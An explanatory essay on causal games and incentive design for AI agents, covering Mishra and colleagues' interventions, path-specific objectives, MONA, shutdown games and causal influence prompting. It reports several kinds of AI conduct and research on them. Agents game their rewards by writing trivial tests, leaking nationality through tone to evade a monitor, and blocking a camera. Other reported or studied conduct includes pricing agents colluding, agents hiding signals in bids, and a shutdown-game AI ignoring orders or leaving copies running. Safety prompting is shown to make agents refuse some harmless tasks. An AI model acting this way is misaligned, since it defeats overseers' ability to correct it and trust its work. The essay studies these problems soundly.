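1. Sort the interventions by audience. Nothing is visible to both sides, so P₁ is empty. P₂ sets the share of hard workers to 1/4 and comes after the worker's choice. Nothing is hidden from both, so there is no block at the end.
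2. Apply P₁, which leaves the game as it was, and find its equilibria. They are the three familiar families.
3. Draw one at random. Suppose it is the one where some hard workers study.
4. Fix the policy of the agent whose turn it is. The worker's rule is now to study with probability 1/2 if she is hard-working, and never if she is lazy. The firm's half of the draw drops out, since the firm has yet to choose.
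5. Apply P₂. Among applicants without degrees, the proportion of hard workers falls from 1/3 to 1/7.
6. Find the equilibria of the changed game, with the worker's rule held fixed. Only the firm can still choose. Its best response is to hire graduates, who are all hard-working, and reject everyone else.
7. Fix the firm's rule and calculate the answer, which is 1/2.

The version of the paper that Mishra and colleagues posted in June 2024 prints these operations in a different order. Lines 6 to 8 draw and fix the policies, and lines 9 and 10 then apply the block. Implementing this order will give wrong answers, because an agent that is supposed to see a block will choose before the block takes effect. For instance, if the draw in step 3 were the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm would keep hiring everyone, and the worker would seem to get 5 when the right answer is 0. The order must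 be a mistake, since it conflicts with the second theorem and with the paper's worked examples, which come out correctly only if the block is applied first.

Agents that have seen the same interventions should choose in the same round, from a single draw. Suppose that neither side knows of the fall, and we fix the worker's rule from the equilibrium where some hard workers study. If the firm then chose in a separate round, it would be indifferent about hiring applicants without degrees, so any probability of hiring them would be a best response. But hard workers are willing to randomise only if that probability is 4/5. Splitting the choice into two rounds would therefore allow combinations of policies that are not equilibria.

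Even when its steps are done in the right order, a single run of the algorithm follows only one random draw. In the example, the result was 1/2, but a different draw in step 3 would have given 0 or −7/4. If a designer had required that workers not end up below zero after the change in the labour market's make-up, a single run could easily have led her to believe wrongly that the requirement was met.

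Repeating the run helps, but it can still miss the worst equilibrium, because some families of equilibria have infinitely many members and the worst may be a single extreme case. When the hidden scheme sends everyone to university, the worker's expected utility falls to −3/2 only if the firm hires graduates with probability exactly 0, and a draw from the whole range between 0 and 1 will almost never be exactly 0. How often a program draws an equilibrium depends on the program, and is little evidence of how likely real agents are to settle on it.

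Hammond and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every equilibrium. For partly visible interventions, this means step 3 must go through every equilibrium instead of drawing one, and step 6 must do the same for each policy fixed before it. This takes a few lines of arithmetic in the job-market game. In games with many agents and several rounds, the number of combinations multiplies with each round, so a designer may have to settle for a bound on the worst case.

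## Can a designer break an unwanted dependence between policies?

A designer can express some requirements by naming a dependence that the changed game's graph must not contain. Mishra and colleagues call this a qualitative specification. She can check it from the graph alone, without knowing the payoffs or searching through equilibria. A quantitative specification puts a bound on outcomes, such as a minimum payoff for the worker, so checking it usually means solving the game.

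A firm might want its best hiring rule not to depend on the worker's policy, so that nobody has to retune the hiring system whenever degrees go in or out of fashion. This independence would also break the cycle between the two policies.

### The two paths behind the dependence

The worker's rule, Π_E, meets both conditions in the relevance test of Hammond and colleagues, through two different paths:

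- **Π_E → E ← T → F.** This path meets the payoff condition. It is open only because the firm observes the collider, education.
- **Π_E → E.** This path meets the observation condition, because the worker's rule determines how often the firm meets graduates.

A remedy has to deal with both paths. If only hard workers applied, a degree would carry no information about temperament, and the first path would be gone. But a firm that never met a graduate could still plan to reject graduates without reducing its payoff, and that plan would become a mistake as soon as somebody studied.

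### Three remedies

The designer could fix the firm's rule, fix the worker's action, or hide the worker's education from the firm. The table gives the results when both sides know about the change before they choose.

| Change | What follows | Worker's expected utility | Firm's expected utility | Who loses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm must hire everyone | Nobody studies | 5 | 1/2 | Firm |
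| Firm must hire graduates only | Everybody studies | 7/2 | 1/2 | Firm |
| Firm must reject everyone | Nobody studies | 0 | −1/2 | Firm |
| Worker must go to university | Firm hires her | 7/2 | 1/2 | Worker |
| Worker must stay away | Firm hires her | 5 | 1/2 | Worker |
| Firm can't see education | Nobody studies, firm hires everyone | 5 | 1/2 | Neither |

Fixing the firm's rule cuts every arrow into Π_O, so any fixed rule meets the specification. Even a rule of rejecting everyone meets it, although both sides would be better off with a rule of hiring everyone. Mishra and colleagues say that fixing the target's policy goes against the spirit of mechanism design, in which the designer shapes the setting and the agents choose for themselves.

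Fixing the worker's action breaks both paths at their first step, since her rule no longer determines her education. The firm stays free to choose its best response. By the standard Mishra and colleagues apply to the first remedy, though, this one is hardly better, because the designer now dictates to the worker instead of the firm, and the specification was never about the worker's behaviour. If the order is to study, a lazy worker also loses 2 units of utility for a degree with no value as a signal.

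Two mistakes would make this remedy fail. The designer might fix the worker's policy instead of the action, and the firm would go on responding to that policy. Or she might fix the action without telling the firm, which would then keep its old hiring rule.

Hiding education removes the arrow from E to O. The collider closes because the firm no longer observes it, and the observation condition no longer applies. The firm again knows only that half of all workers are hard-working, so it hires everyone. The worker can still study, but a degree would lower her payoff by 1 or 2 and bring her no benefit. This is now the only equilibrium, and it was the best one for her in the original game. The firm has fewer hiring rules to choose from because it can't treat graduates differently, but it loses no money.

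These numbers favor hiding education. If only a quarter of workers are hard-working, a firm that can't see education rejects everyone, and the worker gets 0. With degrees visible, there was also an equilibrium in which some graduates found jobs and the worker's expected payoff was 1/4. Hiding education meets the specification with either set of numbers, but with the second it removes a hard worker's only way to get a job.

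### The smallest set of variables to fix

A larger graph may have many paths that carry the unwanted dependence, and a designer would like to disturb as few variables as possible. Fixing any variable on a path breaks that path, because a fixed variable carries no information. Mishra and colleagues' minimum intervention set is the smallest set of variables that includes at least one from every such path. In mathematics, a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set.

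Excluding the rule Π_E itself, the first path in the job-market game contains education (E), temperament (T) and the firm's payoff (F), while the second contains only education. Education is the only variable on both paths, so the minimum intervention set is {E}.

This answer needed no calculation, because every path from an agent's decision rule passes through the decision that rule governs. Fixing that one decision therefore always breaks every path. If a designer only tries to fix as few variables as possible, taking over the other agent's action will always be a solution, even though it is about the most intrusive thing she can do. She learns more from the search if she first rules out the variables she can't or shouldn't fix.

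Even then, a program that looks only for variables to fix along the paths can miss the best remedy. Hiding education from the firm is the only change in the table that leaves both agents free. The program would not find it, because hiding education changes the inputs to the firm's decision O, which lies on neither path.

### Side effects and incentive invariance

An intervention that removes one dependence can also remove others. The job-market graph has six arrows between mechanism variables, three into each side's rule, and the designer wants to remove one. Hiding education removes only that one. Fixing the firm's rule also removes the arrows from the share of hard workers and from the firm's own payoffs, so the firm can't adapt to a change in either. If it must hire everyone and the share falls to 1/4, it earns 3/4 − 3/2 = −3/4, whereas rejecting everyone would earn it −1/4. Fixing the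 worker's action removes the unwanted arrow and all three arrows into her rule, because she has nothing left to decide.

Hiding information can add a dependence between policies, because it may reopen a chain or a fork that the observation was blocking. Revealing information can also add one, by opening a collider. Fixing an ordinary variable can't, because it only deletes arrows, so any path that is open afterwards was open before.

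Mishra and colleagues call an intervention incentive-invariant if it leaves this pattern of relevance unchanged. Hiding education changes the pattern, as intended. Showing the firm each worker's temperament keeps all six arrows, so it is incentive-invariant, but it still changes outcomes a great deal. If we set aside equilibria that rest on non-credible threats, nobody studies, and the firm hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones. The worker's expected utility is 5/2 and the firm's is 3/2, three times what it was. Their total is 4, down from 11/2 in the original equilibrium in which nobody studied, because lazy workers no longer get jobs. So a designer can't assume that an incentive-invariant change is harmless.

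One arrow also matters much less now. A firm that sees temperament doesn't need to know who studies, because hiring hard-working workers and rejecting lazy ones is a best response to any policy the worker might adopt. The arrow from her policy remains only because of the observation condition, which Koller and Milch's narrower test leaves out. A designer who accepted their test could therefore meet the specification by letting the firm see the worker's temperament.

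Extra information can also break a cycle of dependence among trained agents, at least in theory. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. They gave one agent an extra signal and a secondary goal. In their graphs, this intervention replaces the cycle with dependence in only one direction, so the policies can be worked out in order.

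They tried this on a navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to settle on conventions for giving hints. When one agent was steered towards a human convention, agents that learned separately did about as well as agents trained together. When every agent was steered, results on the main task were similar, but the agents often missed the secondary goal. These results fit the prediction from the graph, but they measure performance and don't show whether the dependence itself had gone. The agents also shared a team reward, so the designer didn't face a conflict of interest like the one between a worker and a firm.

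### An illustration with two pricing agents

Suppose two sellers, A and B, each leave their prices to an AI agent, and a regulator wants B's pricing policy not to depend on A's. The concern has some basis in experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports pairs of language-model agents of different sizes in which the larger held a high price and the smaller followed it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a standard set-up in which each agent sees every firm's past prices and its own sales and profit.

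What follows is an illustration, much simpler than those markets. A sets its price, B sees a price list that reflects it, and B then sets its own price. B's sales depend on both prices, and its profit depends on its own price and its sales. Two paths run from A's rule:

- A's rule → A's price → price list
- A's rule → A's price → B's sales → B's profit

Hiding the price list from B breaks the first path but leaves the second. Hiding education worked in the job market because a degree has no effect on the firm's payoff, whereas A's price does affect B's profit. Without the list, B has to estimate A's price from whatever it knows of A's policy, so B's best price may depend on that policy more than before.

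The minimum intervention set is necessarily A's price. If the regulator may not fix either seller's price or profit, the smallest set is the price list and B's sales, so she would have to blank the list and guarantee B a fixed number of customers. B's profit would then be its margin multiplied by a constant, so B would charge the highest price allowed. This fully meets the specification, but B's buyers would pay a monopoly price.

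The arrow from A's policy to B's covers two kinds of response. B may keep its price high because A would punish a cut, or lower its price because A would otherwise take its customers. A regulator wants to stop the first and keep the second, but requiring the arrow to be absent would rule out both.

A rule about information can restrict both the data a system uses at runtime and the data used to train it. RealPage sells software that recommends daily rents to landlords, and in November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) proposed a court judgment that would restrict its use of landlords' sensitive data in both ways. Real-time nonpublic data could no longer determine recommendations, and nonpublic training data would have to be at least a year old. RealPage would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the proposal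 still needed a judge's approval.

A mechanised graph shows runtime data as an arrow into a pricing decision. Training data lets one landlord's past policy shape the rule that prices another's flats, so banning only runtime data would leave a link between their policies. The one-year limit only delays that link. No rule about data could remove the path through sales, because a landlord's vacancies depend on what rivals charge.

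### Independent policies can still do harm

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, tested the common view among economists that rational sellers can keep prices high only by threatening to punish rivals for price cuts. In their model, seller A first deploys a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have. Seller B then draws its prices from a fixed distribution that ignores A's prices, so B can't threaten A. Prices still end up at no less than a constant fraction of the monopoly price. Their proofs give only a small fraction, but their numerical evidence indicates that it is at least 2/e, or about 0.74.

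A simple distribution shows where a figure like this can come from. Let production cost nothing, let the cheaper seller get every sale, and let 1 be the most that buyers will pay. B draws its price so that the chance of exceeding any price p between 1/e and 1 is 1/(e × p), with the last 1/e of probability on a price of exactly 1. Whatever price p in that range A picks, it expects to earn p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e. If B moves a little more probability to the top, A does best just below 1. It then sells only when B charges 1, and earns about 1/e. B sells the rest of the time, at lower prices, and its expected revenue is:

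∫ from 1/e to 1 of p × 1/(e × p²) dp = 1/e

Buyers therefore pay about 2/e on average, when competition would have brought the price close to zero.

B's prices don't depend on A's prices here, but B may have chosen its distribution in response to A's algorithm, so the policies themselves may not be independent. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two short-sighted firms that choose their pricing algorithms independently and update them over time. The firms have no way to collude, explicitly or tacitly, but prices can still rise to collusive levels. A regulator who wants low prices would have to limit the prices themselves, which is a quantitative specification.

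## Which AI designs remove an incentive from the causal graph?

A regulator can cap prices because she can say which prices are too high. Many other things that AI systems influence are harder to set limits on. For example, few people would want to write down which political opinions a news app's users should hold. A designer can instead change the objective the app's AI system is trained on, so that shifting those opinions doesn't help the system achieve it. The designer can often check whether a design does this from the causal graph alone.

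### Response incentives and control incentives

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that an agent has a response incentive for a variable if the variable influences its decision under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and seeing whether his newspaper has arrived. His best policy depends on the forecast, and through it on the weather, so he has a response incentive for both. He has none for the newspaper, which is irrelevant to the grass, or for next week's grass, which comes too late to affect his decision.

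A control incentive concerns what an agent has reason to influence. Mr Jones might like to control the weather, but his sprinkler does nothing to it. He can influence the grass, and he benefits when it is green. The graphical test is that an agent can have a control incentive over a variable only if a directed path, which follows every arrow forwards, runs from its decision through that variable to one of its utilities:

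decision → … → variable → … → utility

The utility at the end of the path also counts. As with the relevance test, a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the payoffs and probabilities, but a path shows only that some payoffs and probabilities on the same graph would create it. This test is easier to apply than the relevance test because influence only follows the arrows, while information can also flow against them (wet ground is evidence of rain).

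In the job-market game, if the firm's hiring rule stays fixed, a path runs from education through the offer to the worker's utility. The worker may therefore have a control incentive over the offer, and she has no other reason to study in that game. No such path runs through her temperament, because education doesn't change it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision to its utility through that outcome. An agent can also cause side effects it does not intend, and Carey's broader term, *impact incentive*, covers these too.

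### A recommender that can change its users' opinions

Suppose a recommender system shows a user one article today and receives a reward of 1 for each click, today and tomorrow. The user is a political moderate. A partisan article has a 50% chance of making her a partisan by tomorrow, and partisans click tomorrow with 90% probability, compared with 50% for moderates. These numbers are only illustrative.

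| Article shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Partisan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The system does best to show the partisan article, even though the user is less likely to click on it. The graph has a path from the article through her opinion to tomorrow's click, so a control incentive over her opinion is possible. To check whether one exists with these numbers, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects only the opinion and one that affects everything else. If the second copy stays at "partisan" and the first changes to "balanced", the total falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The total depends on the first copy, so the system has a control incentive over the user's opinion.

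Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving this path out of the objective. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and they treat users' preferences as an example. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as showing the balanced article.
2. Work out what the delicate variable would be under the default. Here the user stays a moderate.
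3. Score every possible action as if the delicate variable had that value, whatever the action would really do to it.

The balanced article still scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, but the partisan one now scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the system shows the balanced article. The graph of the new objective has no arrow from the article to the opinion, so the system has no control incentive over the opinion.

A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to change users' opinions, but the articles it shows still affect them, and the objective gives it no reason to avoid this. Suppose the partisan article were also the more popular one today, with a click probability of 0.7. It would then score 1.2 against 1.1, so the system would show it to get today's click, and half of such users would become partisans as a side effect.

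The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning it is unlikely to go wrong unless somebody is trying to change it. They admit that stability is hard to prove and that it could fail, for example if the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that radicalise her.

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent whose objective treats the person as always on the path takes the long path and gets 1. It still responds to where he really is, so if he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When a tenth of its actions were random, it sometimes pushed him in by accident and then took the short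 path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

The other experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of recommendation accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the system picked articles at random. Preferences in this simulation are not stable, so removing the control incentive could not stop the drift.

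The second step is also difficult in practice because nobody observes what a user's opinion would have been under the default. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine it, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. A rough estimate, such as assuming the opinion stays at its current value, still removes the control incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action.

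### MONA: removing the incentive to plan for later rewards

To use path-specific objectives, a designer has to know which variables are delicate. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases where she may not know what an agent will tamper with, or may not recognise the tampering when she sees it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If the rewards don't quite match what the designer wants, the agent may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would object to. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a camera and later do something the camera would have caught.

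Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for all the rewards that follow it, which is how an agent learns to prepare a hack in advance. MONA counts only two things, both tied to the action itself:

- Ordinary training: choose action aᵢ to maximise the expected value of rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: choose action aᵢ to maximise rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

Here rᴵᵢ is the immediate reward, and rᴬᵢ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful she expects the action to be for the rest of the task. She must give her approval without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to her.

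In the graph for ordinary training, the action leads to a state, which leads to the next state, and so on to the end of the task. Every state has an arrow to a reward that counts as a utility. MONA keeps the chain of states but leaves only two utilities, the immediate reward and the approval, both attached to the state that the action directly produces.

The paper's main theorem follows from the path test. Under ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, because each lies on a path from the action to some utility. MONA limits this incentive to the state the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, because no path leads from later states or rewards to the two remaining utilities.

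Because the approval is still a utility, the agent can gain by making an action look better than it is. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, so the designer has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The theorem also doesn't prove that multi-step hacks won't happen. An action that earns a high reward by itself may happen to set one up, much as an article chosen for today's click may change a user's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues think that agents are unlikely to stumble on long hacks by accident. They also show that a shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower total reward. In their example, an agent that plans one step ahead ends up with a total reward of 91, while one that plans two steps ahead gets −91.

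There is also a proof that MONA can perform well. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect from that point on, a MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, and if the expert's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. However, "optimal" here refers to the reward as the designer wrote it. If the best way to earn that reward is a hack, approval based on the optimal policy will lead the agent to that hack. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a MONA agent can be both as strong as possible and safe.

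### The three MONA experiments

Each experiment compared MONA with ordinary training. In the two experiments that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence what the agent learned to do in the first step.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Each method had ten training runs, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems to have much left to learn.

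After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant on the basis of the summary alone, earning 1 for a decision that matched the label in the data and −1 for one that didn't. In these invented data, the labels matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and her nationality every time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most:

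0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

In five runs, MONA agents reached roughly this ceiling, while ordinary agents exceeded it. Both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone, by describing the same finances more critically if the applicant was English (always labeled "reject" in the data) than if she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' rewards dropped sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The MONA agents scored lower because they did not discriminate by nationality.

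The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. Training with MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

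The camera task shows a drawback of short-sightedness most clearly, because fully short-sighted agents did the task less reliably when the researchers added noise to the approval. Letting them plan a few steps ahead helped, but planning too far ahead brought back the hack. A designer who doesn't know how many steps a hack takes can't be sure how far ahead the agent can safely plan. A MONA agent is also unlikely to discover brilliant moves that its overseer can't appreciate in advance, such as the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, because those could still do only limited harm.

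### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to an unchanging copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would favour the right nationality. The causal graph explains this result because the variant adds a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval.

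The overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to varying degrees. In the safest method the MONA paper describes, she asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. A less restrictive method is to ask how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and bet that the agent would do well, and she would approve the action without knowing why they bet that way. If she waits for the actual result before deciding, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

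An overseer who revises her standards after seeing how past actions turned out may bring back the incentive, even if she never waits for a result before judging an action. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in actor-critic training, where an actor chooses actions and a critic, which plays the overseer's role, learns to predict how much reward they bring. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path to that score passes through the reward. The actor still behaves as if it were seeking reward, because the critic's policy adapts to the rewards it observes. The path test assumes that nobody else's policy adapts in this way.

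There is little evidence about interactions between several learning agents. Farquhar and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to lead the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and expected MONA to prevent this. The ordinary agents tried to coordinate, sometimes by hiding information in the size of an opening bid, but they always went back to competing. MONA agents competed too, so the trial couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

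Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when a trained classifier supplies the approval. In his reanalysis of the original MONA data, agents trained with perfect approval hacked in 0% of cases and did what the designer intended in 99.9%, while agents trained the ordinary way hacked in 91.5% and behaved as intended in 7.7%. In his best run with a trained classifier, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

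This is little evidence about whether trained approval is safe. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might become competent, or it might learn to hack.

### Shutdown games

An agent that earns reward only while it is running has a reason to avoid being switched off. In a part of his thesis based on joint work with Tom Everitt, Carey studies this problem using shutdown games between a human overseer and an AI system. The AI system acts, the overseer decides whether to order a shutdown, and the AI system then complies or carries on. If the AI system does better by staying on, a path runs from its early actions through the overseer's order to its utility, so it may have a control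 incentive over the order.

Carey describes several ways in which a shutdown button can fail to protect the overseer. The AI system may ignore an order to shut down, influence whether she gives it, or leave behind copies of itself that keep working. His guarantee is that the system will not harm her if it is obedient and cautious and she is vigilant. Roughly, an obedient system shuts down when told to, a cautious one does nothing beforehand that would make shutting down harmful, and a vigilant overseer gives the order whenever she needs to.

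A small invented example shows why each condition matters. Suppose the AI system's work goes well with probability 3/4, giving the overseer a payoff of 4. Otherwise it goes badly, and her payoff is −40 unless a shutdown comes in time. A timely shutdown gives 0, the same as never using the system.

| Condition missing | What happens when the work goes badly | Overseer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
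| None | She orders a shutdown and it takes effect | 3 |
| Obedience | The AI system ignores the order | −7 |
| Caution | It shuts down, but a copy it made earlier carries on | −7 |
| Vigilance | She notices only half the time | −2 |

With all three conditions in place, she gets 3/4 × 4 = 3. Without obedience or caution, the failures reduce this by 1/4 × 40 = 10. If she misses half of the failures, they reduce it by 5.

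Removing a control incentive can only partly help an overseer keep control of an AI system. A system with no control incentive over the overseer's order has no reason to deceive her, but it may still ignore her, since obedience requires a response incentive for the order. It may also copy itself for reasons unrelated to the order. Vigilance depends on the overseer as well as the system, so changing the system's objective cannot guarantee it.

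### Letting a language model draw the diagram

Causal influence prompting uses the same kind of graph without changing how the agent learns. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws a causal influence diagram, essentially a causal game with one agent, before it starts a task. The model uses functions built on PyCID to add variables and arrows, and a checker tests for errors such as cycles. The diagram then goes into the agent's prompt as text, along with instructions to consider each action's possible consequences. After each action, the model can revise the diagram.

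In one test, a user asked an agent to share her latest text message, which contained a verification code. An agent using an ordinary safety prompt said it shouldn't share sensitive information and then shared the message anyway. The agent with a diagram that included "Privacy Violation" among the utilities asked for her consent.

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the results on harmful tasks were:

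| Tasks | Refused with an existing safety prompt | Refused with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 35 high-risk tasks on a phone | about 26% | 80% |
| 4,050 cases of risky code | 31% | 47% |
| 176 openly harmful requests | about 74% | 87% |

On the risky code, attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 54%. Revising the diagram mattered most in the phone tasks, where dangers often appear only after the task has begun. Without revision, the agent refused 37% of the high-risk phone tasks. The diagram also helped the agent resist instructions hidden in messages and posts. It resisted them in seven tasks out of ten, up from one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted them in only one in ten, and it sometimes added false information from the hidden instructions to its diagram.

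The added caution led GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to complete up to 14% fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked permission before reading messages. Each action also cost about three times as much as with the simpler prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the causal diagram and how much from the extra reasoning. Giving the simpler prompts the same budget would help separate the two.

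Path-specific objectives and MONA change what an agent learns to pursue, so the path test applies to the new objective. A diagram in a prompt only gives an already trained model another observation. Adding "Privacy Violation" to the diagram as a utility may cue the model to avoid something it already tends to avoid, but it doesn't change the rewards that shaped the model's policy. If those rewards gave the model an incentive to deceive its overseer, that incentive would remain after it drew the diagram, and it could omit the deception from it.

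## How do payments and penalties change what agents choose?

Only the people who train an agent can change its training objective. A designer working with agents that somebody else built can still pay them for some outcomes and fine them for others. In a causal game, these payments and fines change the table that determines an agent's utility, which may lead to new equilibria.

A designer who uses payments usually has a quantitative specification in mind, such as a minimum for the worker's expected utility or for her chance of a job. If the game has several equilibria, she also has to decide which of them to compare. Mishra and colleagues use a strict test, in which the worst equilibrium after the change must be at least as good as the best one before it. If f is the outcome she cares about, the test is:

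lowest f(π) among the new equilibria ≥ highest f(π) among the old equilibria

A change that passes the test can't make things worse, whichever equilibrium the agents were in and whichever they move to. The test is so strict that even leaving a game unchanged can fail it. In the job-market game, the worker's expected utility ranges from 7/2 to 5 across equilibria, so making no change fails because that utility could fall from 5 to 7/2 if the agents switched equilibria.

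### A town where everyone works hard

To illustrate the test, Mishra and colleagues imagine EffortVille, a town where all workers are hard-working. This is the job-market game with the share of hard workers set to 1, and both sides know it. Hiring now brings the firm 3 and rejecting costs it 1, so it hires every kind of applicant it actually meets. Two families of equilibria remain:

- Nobody studies. The firm hires applicants without degrees, and the worker gets 5.
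- Everybody studies. The firm hires graduates, and would hire someone without a degree with probability at most 4/5. The worker gets 4.

If only some workers studied, the firm would hire every applicant, with or without a degree. Nobody would then have a reason to pay for a degree, so this can't be an equilibrium.

Whether the change passes depends on what the designer measures.

| Outcome measured | Best before | Worst after | Passes? |
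|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Worker's expected utility | 5 | 4 | No |
| Firm's expected utility | 1/2 | 3 | Yes |
| Sum of the two utilities | 11/2 | 7 | Yes |

The change fails on the worker's expected utility because of the equilibrium where everybody studies. That equilibrium relies on the firm's threat to reject applicants without a degree, which isn't credible because the firm would lose 4 by rejecting one. If the designer excludes equilibria that rely on such threats, only the one where nobody studies remains, and the change passes on all four measures.

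In the original game, the chance of a job is below 1 only when some hard workers study. Graduates are then a quarter of applicants and always get a job, while other applicants get one with probability 4/5. The average chance across all applicants is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 = 17/20. The version of the paper posted in June 2024 gives 9/10, which is the chance for hard-working applicants only. Its list of equilibria also appears to swap attending and not attending university.

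The figure of 9/10 would be right for EffortVille if neither the workers nor the firm knew about the change. Both would keep their old rules, and one in ten applicants would still be rejected even though all of them would be hard-working. The hidden change would therefore fail the test on jobs, which the public change passes.

### A reward that only one player knows about

Hiding a reward from one player can do more harm than offering no reward. Mishra and colleagues show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

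| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. Their payoffs total −4, but would have totaled −2 if both had cooperated.

Suppose the designer raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from −1 to 0 and tells only Alice. Bob still defects. If Alice responds by cooperating half the time, their total payoff is −5 when she cooperates and −4 when she defects, which averages −4.5. The reward has lowered the total, and the designer never pays it because Bob never cooperates.

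Alice has no obvious reason to cooperate. If Bob cooperates, she now gets 0 either way, and if he defects, she gets −5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is never worse for her and is better when Bob defects, so defection weakly dominates cooperation.

The result depends on what Alice thinks Bob knows. If she assumes that he has also heard about the reward, she sees a game with two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. If she chooses between them with equal probability, she cooperates half the time. If she is instead confident that both will cooperate, she always cooperates, and the total falls to −5. But if she realises that Bob hasn't heard, she expects him to defect and does the same, so the total stays at −4. Mishra and colleagues' own theorem gives this last result, because it fixes Bob's policy before Alice responds to the reward.

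Announcing the reward to both players would pass the strict test, since the total would be 0 if they both cooperated and −4 if they both defected. But it wouldn't give either player a firm reason to cooperate, because each would have to trust the other not to defect and would lose 3 if the other did.

### The price of making cooperation dominant

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) calculate what it costs a designer to influence a game when the players need not trust each other to follow a particular equilibrium. The designer can only promise extra payments that depend on what the players do. She can't change the rules of the game, forbid an action or collect a fine. The players only have to avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

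The *k* in the title is the most the designer has to pay out when the players behave this way. For a finite game in which each player has at least two strategies, the lowest possible *k* for a desired outcome z is:

k(z) = Σ over players i of the most that i could gain by deviating alone from z

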